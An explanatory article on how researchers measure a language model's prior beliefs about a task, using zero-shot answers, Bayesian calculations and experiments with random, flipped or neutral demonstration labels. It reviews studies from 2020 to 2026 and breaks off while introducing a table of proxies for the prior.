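# Measuring a language model's prior beliefs about a task and their pull on its predictions

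## What a task prior is and what can be measured about it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training on a vast body of writing leaves it with expectations about many tasks, such as which reviews count as favourable, what a French translation looks like, and which remarks people would call angry. These expectations are the model's task prior. When a user shows the model a few labelled examples of a task, its answer depends partly on the examples and partly on the prior. The prior matters in practice because users who supply examples usually want the model to follow them, and it does not always do so.

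### One prompt, two predictions

In-context learning means performing a task from instructions and examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training). The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Here is an invented prompt for labelling emotions, with an instruction modelled on one in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024).

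| Part of the prompt | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Choose none, one or several of eleven emotions for each message | |
| Demonstration | "Third interview this week and I think this one is mine" | joy, optimism |
| Demonstration | "Train cancelled again. Naturally." | anger, pessimism |
| Query | "They picked me!! Starting Monday" | (the model fills this in) |

A demonstration is an input with its label. If we delete both demonstrations, the prompt contains only the instruction and the query, and the model's answer is its zero-shot prediction. Suppose that answer is "joy, surprise". If we then restore the demonstrations with correct labels, the model's answer is its posterior prediction, which might be "joy, optimism" or still "joy, surprise".

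Both answers are reasonable, which makes emotion a good test case. The eleven emotions come from the tweet dataset in *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018). About seven people labelled each tweet, and the organisers kept an emotion if more than a quarter of the responses named it, so two people out of seven were enough. Agreement was modest, with Fleiss' kappa averaging 0.21 over the English labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Joy is a label on 39.3% of the English tweets and surprise on 5.2%. The instruction doesn't include the two-in-seven rule or the fact that surprise is rare. A model can therefore read a message sensibly and still disagree with the dataset, and only the demonstrations show how these annotators behaved.

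The task prior is what the model would answer across all the task's inputs before it had any evidence about the task. Nobody can observe it directly, so the zero-shot prediction serves as a stand-in, or prior proxy. This proxy is slightly imperfect because the instruction is already evidence about the task, and its wording can shift the answer. Brown and colleagues add that a zero-shot prompt can leave even a person unsure what format the answer should take, so a poor zero-shot answer may reflect confusion about the format rather than any belief about emotions. Chochlakis and colleagues had this problem with their smaller models, which could not follow the instruction without demonstrations, and they left out the zero-shot results for those models. As a proxy, they preferred a prompt whose demonstrations have random labels.

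### The Bayesian picture

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability assigned before seeing some data, and a posterior is that probability revised afterwards. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning in these terms, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

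Their starting point is that documents hang together. A Wikipedia biography tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that has to predict the next word does better if it works out early on that it is reading a biography. Xie and colleagues call the hidden thing it works out a concept. Now take a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and breaking off after "Marie Curie was". No ordinary document reads like that, but the examples share a concept, and a model in the habit of inferring concepts will continue with "Polish". With "task" in place of "concept", Bayes' rule describes the inference in one line:

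p(task | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | task) × p(task)

The last factor is the belief that training left behind. The factor before it is how well each candidate task accounts for the demonstrations. To answer a query, the model averages over tasks:

p(answer | query, demonstrations) = Σ p(answer | query, task) × p(task | demonstrations)

Suppose a model could apply either of two labelling conventions, one that labels excited messages "surprise" and one that labels them "optimism", and that training left odds of 9 to 1 for the first. If each demonstration is three times as probable under the second convention, two demonstrations bring the odds to even and four bring them to 1 to 9. Because the likelihood ratios multiply, a few demonstrations can outweigh a strong prior, provided each one distinguishes between the conventions.

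Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the weight on every wrong concept, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. This holds if each example provides more information about the concept than is lost in the unnatural transitions between examples (a biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"). Longer examples also help, because the input text is evidence about the task even without its label. As a later post by Stanford AI Lab explains, the kind of input, the set of possible labels, the layout and the pairing of inputs with labels therefore all help the model locate a task it already knows.

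The assumptions are strong: the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between unseen states), the model reproduces that mixture exactly, and the mixture includes the right concept. To test whether real networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about ten million tokens, from five concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when the training data held only one concept. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training.

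That last result is hard to reconcile with one in the Stanford post, where GPT-3 did almost perfectly on an invented task with deliberately unnatural labels, in which sports map to animals and vegetables map to sports. The post suggests that a concept may be built from parts, such as a meaning and a syntactic operation, and that a model can combine familiar parts in a new way. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to refute, since nearly any new task combines familiar parts.

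The Bayesian picture is a model of the behaviour, not an established fact about it. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises patterns from its training. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that the network's computation at best approximates the answers Bayes' rule would give, and that the network does not apply the rule to an explicit prior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still uses the Bayesian picture and extends it to large models in practical settings, while *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* treats it as a hypothesis to test.

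Zhao points out that any finite set of demonstrations fits many rules that disagree on the query, which is true whether or not models are Bayesian. Something other than the demonstrations must determine which rule the model applies. A model with no prior could not generalise from two labelled messages to a third, so the questions to answer are how strongly the prior affects predictions and whether demonstrations that contradict it can override it.

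### Content, strength and stability

People who ask about a model's prior may mean its content (for example, that a message expresses surprise), its strength (how much contrary evidence would change the answer), or its stability (whether the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded without changing the task). A zero-shot prediction gives evidence about the prior's content but almost none about its strength or stability.

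The beta distribution, a standard tool in statistics, shows why. If the task is narrowed to estimating how often this dataset's annotators mark an excited message with surprise, Beta(a, b) is a convenient way to describe a belief about that rate. It is roughly equivalent to having seen a + b past cases, a with the label and b without it. Its mean is a/(a + b). After n new cases, s of them with the label, the mean becomes (a + s)/(a + b + n). The total a + b is the prior's effective sample size, which *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review of trial methods, describes as the number of observations the prior is worth.

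Two models can both put 70% on surprise in the zero-shot setting, one with a belief like Beta(7, 3) and the other with a belief like Beta(70, 30). If each is then shown ten excited messages that the annotators did not mark with surprise, the first model drops to 7/20, or 35%, and the second to 70/110, or about 64%. The table adds a much weaker belief with the same mean, Beta(1.4, 0.6), which appears as a prior in *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*.

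| Belief | Effective sample size | Zero-shot | After ten contrary cases | Contrary cases needed to fall below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.4, 0.6) | 2 | 70% | 12% | 1 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 70% | 35% | 5 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 100 | 70% | 64% | 41 |

The zero-shot column can't distinguish these models. The strength of a prior shows only when evidence contradicts it, so an experiment on strength needs demonstrations that disagree with the prior, and should preferably vary how many it uses. The example is simpler than the real situation, because a language model has no explicit a and b. Even in medical statistics, according to the review of trial methods, different ways of computing an effective sample size can give different values when the prior is more complicated than a beta distribution.

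Stability is a separate property. A prior in the strict sense belongs to the task, so it should not change when someone replaces a line break in the prompt with a comma. Models are more sensitive to the prompt than that. In one test on their artificial data, Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. Instability also makes a prior's strength harder to measure. If a model's answers change whenever the prompt changes, a difference between its zero-shot and few-shot answers may have nothing to do with the labels in the demonstrations.

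### Three things that go by the name "prior"

Papers use the word for at least three things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

The term "task prior" sometimes means label bias, a preference for certain labels whatever the input. A model biased towards "joy" will favour that label even for a complaint about trains or a blank message.

"Prior" sometimes means a belief about how inputs map to labels, for example that a sarcastic "thanks a lot" counts as anger. Chochlakis and colleagues use the word this way, and it matches the definition of "task prior" above. One can tell such a belief from label bias because the answer changes when the input changes.

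A prior can also be a remembered fact. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a prompt contains a passage that names Sydney instead. The experimenter checks which answer the model gives. There is no labelling convention to infer in this case, and sticking to the prior may be right, whereas a model that sticks to its own idea of "surprise" after forty demonstrations has failed at its task.

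The first two are easy to confuse in data. A model that answers "joy" to every input gives the same answers with and without demonstrations, which looks like a very strong belief about emotions.

### Scoring answers that are sets

Right-or-wrong scoring is too crude for comparing predictions that may contain several labels. The usual choice for the tweet data is the Jaccard score, which Mohammad and colleagues made the official measure of their competition. For one tweet, it is the number of labels that two sets share, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If the dataset has {joy, optimism} and the model answers {joy, surprise}, they share one of three distinct labels, so the score is 1/3. The score for a dataset is the average over its tweets.

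To compute F1 for a single label, let TP be the number of tweets that both the model and the dataset give that label, FP the number that only the model does, and FN the number that only the dataset does. Then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Micro F1 adds up the counts for all labels and applies the formula once. Macro F1 applies the formula to each label and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

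A model that ignores a rare label can look excellent or mediocre depending on the measure. For example, a dataset might have 100 tweets and only two labels, with joy on 40 tweets, surprise on 5 others and no label on the remaining 55. If a model labels joy correctly on every tweet but never predicts surprise, its micro F1 is 80/85, or 0.94, while its macro F1 is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. Its Jaccard score is 0.95 if tweets with neither true nor predicted labels count as full agreement, and 0.89 if they are left out. A model's prior can easily differ from the dataset on rare labels, so the choice of measure can affect conclusions about the prior.

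All three measures are symmetric, meaning that swapping the two sets of answers does not change the score. Chochlakis and colleagues rely on this to use the same formula for comparing a model's answers with the dataset and for comparing its few-shot answers with its own zero-shot answers. The two scores are then on the same scale.

### Answers or probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes one. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Users reach a closed model only through a company's interface, and the company decides what to return, so a study can count on getting only the text of the answer. Chochlakis and colleagues wanted to use the same measure for GPT-3.5 and open models such as Llama 2, so they compared final answers throughout.

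They had a second reason, which would apply even with full access. When exactly one label is correct, it is simple to rescale the probabilities of the label words to sum to one, so 0.35 for "joy" and 0.15 for "anger" become 70% and 30%. There is no such obvious method for sets of labels. Eleven emotions make 2,048 possible sets, and the model writes each set out as a sequence. It tends to follow the order in which the prompt listed the emotions, which affects the probabilities in ways that have little to do with the message.

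Recording only the model's answers loses information, though. These experiments usually run at temperature 0, where the model always gives its most probable answer. The model with the Beta(70, 30) belief would keep answering "surprise" through forty contrary demonstrations, even as its probability for that answer fell from 70% to 50%. A researcher comparing only answers would see no effect until the forty-first. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature and counting them recovers some of the lost information but takes many more calls to the model.

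## Experiments that randomise, flip or rename the labels

The simplest way to give a model evidence against its prior is to edit the labels in the demonstrations. Since 2022, researchers have assigned labels at random, swapped them systematically, or replaced them with meaningless symbols. The table shows each change applied to two invented restaurant reviews.

| Labels | "Best noodles in town" | "An hour's wait for cold soup" | Effect of the change |
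|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | None: demonstrations and prior agree |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | Removes the mapping from inputs to labels |
| Flipped | negative | positive | Sets the mapping against the prior |
| Neutral | A | B | Removes the help of the label names |

Random and flipped labels are very different tests, as a small Bayesian calculation shows. Suppose a model assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and a 90% probability that each label follows whichever meaning the annotators use. A demonstration that fits the usual meaning multiplies the odds by nine, and one that contradicts it divides them by nine. Random labels contradict the usual meaning about half the time, so they don't shift the odds in a consistent direction, though chance can still move them a long way. If ten of 16 labels contradict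 the usual meaning and six fit it, the odds fall by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Flipped labels divide the odds by nine every time. After three demonstrations the odds are almost even, and after four they favour the reversed meaning by more than six to one.

Random labels are a poor test of a prior's strength because their effect on any one prompt depends on which labels are drawn. They are more useful as a proxy for the prior, when averaged over many draws, because the prompts contain the inputs, the label set and the layout but no consistent mapping from inputs to labels.

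Neutral labels remove only part of the prior's influence. A model that sees reviews marked A and B has to learn which symbol goes with which kind of review, but it can still use its prior to guess that the labels mark sentiment rather than length.

### Do the labels need to be correct?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, reported that random labels barely hurt. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt normally held 16 demonstrations. They got answers from each model in two ways: the direct method compares the probability of each label given the input, and the channel method compares the probability of the input given each label. (GPT-3 and the second-largest model ran on only six of the datasets, to save money.)

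Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations kept most of their benefit even when every label was wrong, although GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly ten points in classification.

Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label set with random English words lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points and barely changed the channel method's. They argue that demonstrations mostly show a model what kind of text and labels to expect, and that the model already learned the mapping from inputs to labels in training.

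According to a footnote, however, several of the models that used the direct method did no better than guessing on many datasets, even with correct labels, so they had no above-chance accuracy there for wrong labels to reduce.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, disputed the finding a few months later. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was as much as 80 points higher than with entirely wrong ones. They objected that averages over many datasets hide cases like this one, and they measured each dataset separately by fitting a straight line:

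accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

The slope β₁ is called sensitivity. Its highest average over 17 classification datasets was 0.309, meaning that accuracy fell by about 31 points when the labels went from all correct to all wrong. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, and it was lowest where the model could hardly do the task.

Their second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, is the share of the benefit from demonstrations that depends on correct pairing:

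ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

If the three accuracies are 80%, 70% and 50%, the ratio is 10/30, or one third. The ratio depends heavily on the zero-shot accuracy. If a model gets the answer format wrong without demonstrations, its zero-shot accuracy will be low, which makes the denominator large and the ratio small even if the labels matter a great deal.

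Much of this dispute arises from differences in experimental set-up. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method, accuracy and all 17 datasets, but the result they contrasted with their own came from the channel method, macro F1 and five datasets. They also found that the channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels. The 80-point gap is between correct labels and entirely wrong ones, which contradict the prior, whereas the main result of Min and colleagues concerns random labels, which agree with the prior part of the time.

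*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how edited demonstrations affect newer models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. The study changed sentences from film reviews, for example by turning "I can say" into "I can't say", and updated the labels so that every demonstration remained correct. Accuracy on ordinary reviews still fell, in some cases below the zero-shot level. The inputs therefore still matter in newer models, and a drop in accuracy after someone edits a prompt is not always due to the labels.

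The other warning is about random labels that happen to be all the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to eight billion parameters eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", and then described a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got none right with eight "cat" labels, but 42% right when one of the eight was "dog". If an experimenter chooses each label by tossing a coin, one prompt in 128 will have only one label when there are eight demonstrations, and one in eight will when there are four. Anyone who uses short random-label prompts as a proxy for the model's prior should check that every label appears.

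Liu also labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that varied nonsense should be uninformative, so this result is inconsistent with the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. That seems too strong, because the demonstrations are good evidence that the answer will be one of the nonsense words, and a Bayesian learner would use that evidence.

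### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two processes that most of these experiments mix together. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task the demonstrations come from and applies its prior. In task learning, it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that it did not have before. They define pure task recognition by a condition on the model's predictions:

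p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

On the left, the model gets the demonstrations as input-label pairs. On the right, it gets the same inputs and labels without information about which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing has no effect on the answer.

To separate the processes, Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and neutral labels on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using up to 32 demonstrations. A model given random labels can rely only on recognition, while neutral labels, such as digits or letters, require learning. Even digits can have a meaning left over from training (models associated "0" with negative), so the researchers reassigned the digits to the classes for every prompt.

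With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about ten points above chance with eight demonstrations. With neutral labels, small models did badly even when given more demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct natural labels, but the largest LLaMA model was still less accurate. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

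This is good evidence that larger models do something beyond recognition. It is a weaker measure of how much label names help, because the prompts with neutral labels also left out the task description. Pan and colleagues also concede that the apparent learning could be a more advanced kind of recognition, in which the model maps the new symbols onto a concept it already has.

A later experiment supports that suspicion. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models of three to four billion parameters label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". The models tied each label to the class of the sentence before it, then looked up the label whose class matched the query. In these tests, the demonstrations could attach new labels only to classes that the network already represented internally in a simple form. The models could not use rules about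 digits or the third letter of a word, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the network by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

The two processes may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during training and found that they compete. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

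Random labels have a very different effect when there are many possible answers, rather than the short list of labels in the tasks above. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) included 17 simple recall tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The scores below are macro F1, multiplied by 100, for Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 demonstrations in every row except the first.

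| Demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1 |
| All correct | 69.6 |
| Half correct | 64.0 |
| Answers shuffled among the questions | 14.7 |

Half the pairs worked nearly as well as all of them, presumably because a few are enough to identify the relation "capital of". Shuffled answers were much worse than no demonstrations. When a task has two labels, a randomly chosen label is right half the time, but shuffled capitals are almost always wrong, so they contradict the model's prior as well as withholding the mapping.

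### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, by Wei, Lu and colleagues at Google (2023), is the standard reference on flipped labels. They used six two-label tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions, with 16 demonstrations per class. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that scores 90% with correct labels would score 10% with every label flipped if it followed the demonstrations perfectly.

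OpenAI's text-davinci-002 mostly followed the flipped labels. Its average accuracy was 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them flipped, so about 77.5% of its answers followed the demonstrations. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%, but smaller models generally changed their answers little. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger, but later emotion experiments by Chochlakis and colleagues called this into question. All these models are now several generations old.

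Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. With neutral labels, the tuned version of the smallest PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the original. With flipped labels, none of the tuned versions fell below chance accuracy. The researchers interpret these results as showing that tuning made the models better at learning new mappings but increased their reliance on the meaning of label names even more.

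An accuracy of 50% is hard to interpret in this design, because the model may be following the demonstrations on half the queries or guessing on all of them. The probabilities it assigns to the labels help to distinguish these cases. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured accuracy, the log-likelihood of the correct label, and entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several labels. They tested models such as LLaMA and Falcon with as many demonstrations as each combination of task and model allowed, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

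When a model could do the original task, it usually did significantly worse on the flipped version, and the differences in entropy were especially clear. The models did learn from the labels, but Kossen and colleagues concluded that the relationships learned in training have "a lasting effect" that demonstrations cannot overcome. They measured a gap that remained at the longest prompts these models could take, but longer prompts or better models might close it.

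### An override rate that had to be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. The prompts contained one, two, four or eight demonstrations, with labels that were either correct ("natural") or systematically swapped ("inverted"). The "semantic override rate" was exactly 0% in every condition, and Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts can't make models of this size adopt reversed labels.

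The result follows from the definition. If y* is the true label of an input and φ(y*) is the label it gets after inversion, the override rate under inverted demonstrations is

P(answer = y* and answer = φ(y*))

The inversion changes every label, so φ(y*) never equals y*. To score on a favourable review, an answer would have to be both POS and NEG. A model therefore scores zero by definition, whether it follows the inverted demonstrations perfectly or ignores them completely.

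The informative measure is the share of answers that equal φ(y*), the true label after remapping, which Krishna Kumar calls prompt alignment. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label 92.5% of the time with eight natural demonstrations and 47.4% of the time with eight inverted ones. The other 52.6% of its answers in the inverted condition followed the inversion.

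We can calculate the same figure for all eight models. SST-2 has two labels and the study excluded answers that matched neither, so every inaccurate answer must match the flipped label.

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 inverted | 4 inverted | 8 inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 9.5% | 21.5% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 9.6% | 13.4% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2% | 7.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
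| Llama 3.2 3B (tuned) | 36.2% | 23.9% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B (tuned) | 15.8% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B (tuned) | 10.4% | 9.9% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B (tuned) | 51.1% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B (tuned) | 5.9% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

The first column is needed to interpret the others because, without demonstrations, an answer that matches the flipped label is just a mistake. Gemma 3 1B made so many of these mistakes that eight inverted demonstrations reduced the number of matches, probably by showing the model what the task was. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did move towards the flipped labels, with matches rising from 9.5% to 62.6%. Its resulting accuracy on the original labels, 37.4%, is well below the 50% threshold that Wei and colleagues used to test whether a model had overridden its prior. Their GPT-3 models never got below that threshold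 on average, even at 175 billion parameters. The Llama result is therefore evidence against the claim that small models cannot flip their labels.

On some tasks, inverted labels improved accuracy instead. When the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had to judge whether two questions were duplicates, it scored 40.6% without demonstrations and 71.6% with eight whose labels were all inverted. Krishna Kumar suggests that a model learns something about the task even from corrupted examples when its prior is weak.

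With more than two labels, a model can lose accuracy without following the demonstrations. On news articles with four topics, the inversion replaced each label with the next in a cycle, so "world" became "sports". The tuned Llama's accuracy fell to 43.9%, about half its score with natural labels. Only 20.8% of its answers matched the inverted label, and 35.3% matched neither, so most of its errors came from confusion rather than from following the demonstrations.

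In all eight models, the share of SST-2 answers that followed the inversion was still rising between four and eight demonstrations, the most the experiment tested. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. Liu cites it as evidence that long prompts can overcome biases from training, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that label meanings in smaller models are hard to override even with hundreds of examples. These summaries could both be true if the result depends on model size, but they suggest very different things about how permanent a prior is.

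### Learning a flip without much of a prior

Wang, Tse and Zhu found that all seven of their models, each with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, learned flipped labels from demonstrations. This is almost the opposite of what Krishna Kumar concluded in a study published a month later. Three of the models were transformers, the usual design, which can use every earlier token directly. Two were state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead, and two were hybrids. The study used 16 classification datasets on subjects such as hate speech and climate claims, with 4 to 32 demonstrations.

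They flipped the labels in both the prompt and the test set, so a high score means the model followed the flip. The scores are macro F1, multiplied by 100.

| Model | No demonstrations, true labels | No demonstrations, flipped labels | 32 flipped demonstrations, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.8 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.7 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.7 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
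| Hymba 1.5B (hybrid) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2 1.2B (hybrid) | 34.5 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| Mamba 1.4B (state-space) | 34.6 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2 1.3B (state-space) | 34.1 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

Every model learned something from the flipped demonstrations, gaining between 5.5 and 9.2 points, but the first two columns show that the models had very little to overcome. Before seeing any demonstrations, six of the seven agreed better with the flipped labels than with the true ones, and the seventh agreed with both about equally. Llama 3.2 1B even did better with 32 flipped demonstrations than with 32 correct ones, which gave it 38.8 against the true labels. A model with a strong and accurate prior would not behave this way. The experiment shows that small models of several designs can learn an unfamiliar mapping, but it provides little evidence about whether they can abandon a mapping they already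 favour.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, used a task on which the model did have prior beliefs to give up. In Navigate, a model reads a list of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. The researchers swapped "yes" and "no" and tested Gemma-2 27B in three ways. They put examples in the prompt, used them for fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights), or did both by fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples.

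Prompting alone worked very poorly with the flipped labels. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when combined with examples in the prompt. The same examples evidently contained enough information to learn the reversal, so the model's difficulty was in using them without a change to its weights. This result comes from one task and one model.

In flipped-label experiments, a method can look less influenced by its prior just because it is worse at the task. In these results, plain fine-tuning with fewer than ten examples scored higher than the methods that had examples in the prompt, although it was close to random guessing. The models with examples in the prompt solved the puzzle correctly but gave the wrong word for the answer, which scores worse than guessing.

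In another test, Bornschein and colleagues added an instruction during both training and testing saying that all the answers were flipped. Accuracy improved considerably for both kinds of fine-tuning, which suggests that a one-sentence explanation may partly substitute for many demonstrations.

### Separating the two influences

Flipped labels alone can't show how much of an answer comes from the demonstrations and how much from the prior, because the answer shows only which had the stronger influence. To get around this, Gao and Gao (2026) gave each model the same prompt twice, once with natural labels and once with those labels swapped. Each time they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label.

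With natural labels, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words push in the same direction. With flipped labels, they push in opposite directions. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows word meaning, then

natural margin = R + P
flipped margin = R − P

so R is half the sum of the two margins and P is half their difference. For Qwen3 8B, the margins were 6.74 and 1.05, which gives R = 3.90 and P = 2.85. The prompts contained twelve demonstrations and covered four distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, and good or bad.

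| Qwen3 base model | Natural margin | Flipped margin | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The split shows that in the smallest model, the prior and the flipped demonstrations have nearly equal and opposite influences. They cancel out, leaving a margin of −0.03, so the model looks indifferent to the flipped labels when judged only by its answers. In the largest model, the margin of 1.05 favours the demonstrated label by odds of about 2.9 to 1. The prior got stronger with size, but the influence of the demonstrations grew faster.

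This changes the interpretation of the 2023 result on model size, because the smaller models also had the ability to follow demonstrations. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of components at all four sizes, including a group that reduces the influence of word meaning. This group's effect grew from 1.7 units of log-probability in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest.

In the instruction-tuned version of the 4B model, both parts were about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, with R at 7.30 and P at 6.75. The ratio of P to R was 0.92, compared with 0.88 in the base model, so tuning made the model more confident in both directions without changing the balance much. In the older PaLM models, tuning had shifted the balance clearly towards the prior.

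The split assumes that word meaning influences predictions equally in both versions of the prompt, which may be false if a model gives familiar meanings less weight when the prompt contradicts them. The tasks are also easy, and the comparison of model sizes covers only one model family, up to eight billion parameters.

### Why the flipped-label results disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that their conclusions are difficult to line up.

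| Study | Model size | Demonstrations | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 540B | 16 per class | 6 | Accuracy against true labels |
| Krishna Kumar | 1B to 12B | 1 to 8 in total | 8 | Accuracy against true labels, and share following the inversion |
| Wang, Tse and Zhu | 1B to 1.5B | 4 to 32 in total | 16 | Macro F1 against flipped labels |
| Bornschein and colleagues | 27B | Up to 150 examples | 1 | Accuracy against flipped labels |
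| Gao and Gao | 0.6B to 8B | 12 in total | 4 | Difference in log-probability |

The number of demonstrations is probably the most important difference. Wei and colleagues gave their models 32 demonstrations on a task with two labels, four times Krishna Kumar's maximum. The small models that did poorly saw few demonstrations and the large models that succeeded saw many, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of model size from that of the number of demonstrations.

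The wording of the prompt also matters. Krishna Kumar began each prompt with an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG, and kept it when inverting the labels. The inverted demonstrations then contradicted the instruction as well as the model's prior, so a model that answered POS to a favourable review was following the instruction. Gao and Gao's prompts contained only sentences and labels, so the demonstrations were the only statement of the task.

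The way researchers collect answers can also change the result. Krishna Kumar let the models write up to three tokens and dropped any answer that didn't match a label, whereas Wang, Tse and Zhu took whichever permitted label had the most probable first token. On one sentiment dataset, Krishna Kumar's method excluded 12.2% of the tuned Llama's zero-shot answers. If those answers were for the reviews that were hardest to classify, the model's prior will look more accurate than it was, and the flipped labels will seem to have opposed a stronger prior than they did.

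## Measuring pull by comparing answers

Flipping labels works best when a task has only two. A combination of emotions such as "joy, optimism" has no obvious opposite, so a task in which eleven emotions can occur in any combination needs another method. In March 2024, Chochlakis and colleagues, mainly at the University of Southern California, proposed one that uses correctly labelled demonstrations. They compared a model's few-shot answers with the dataset's labels and with the answers the same model gives when its prompt contains no correct labels. If the few-shot answers are closer to those answers than to the dataset's labels, the model has presumably stayed near its prior, a tendency they called the pull of the prior.

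### Three proxies for the prior

The method needs a proxy for the model's prior, and the researchers tried three. The table shows how each would apply to the complaint about a cancelled train, which the annotators labelled "anger, pessimism".

| Proxy | How the demonstrations get their labels | Possible labels for the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | There are no demonstrations | None |
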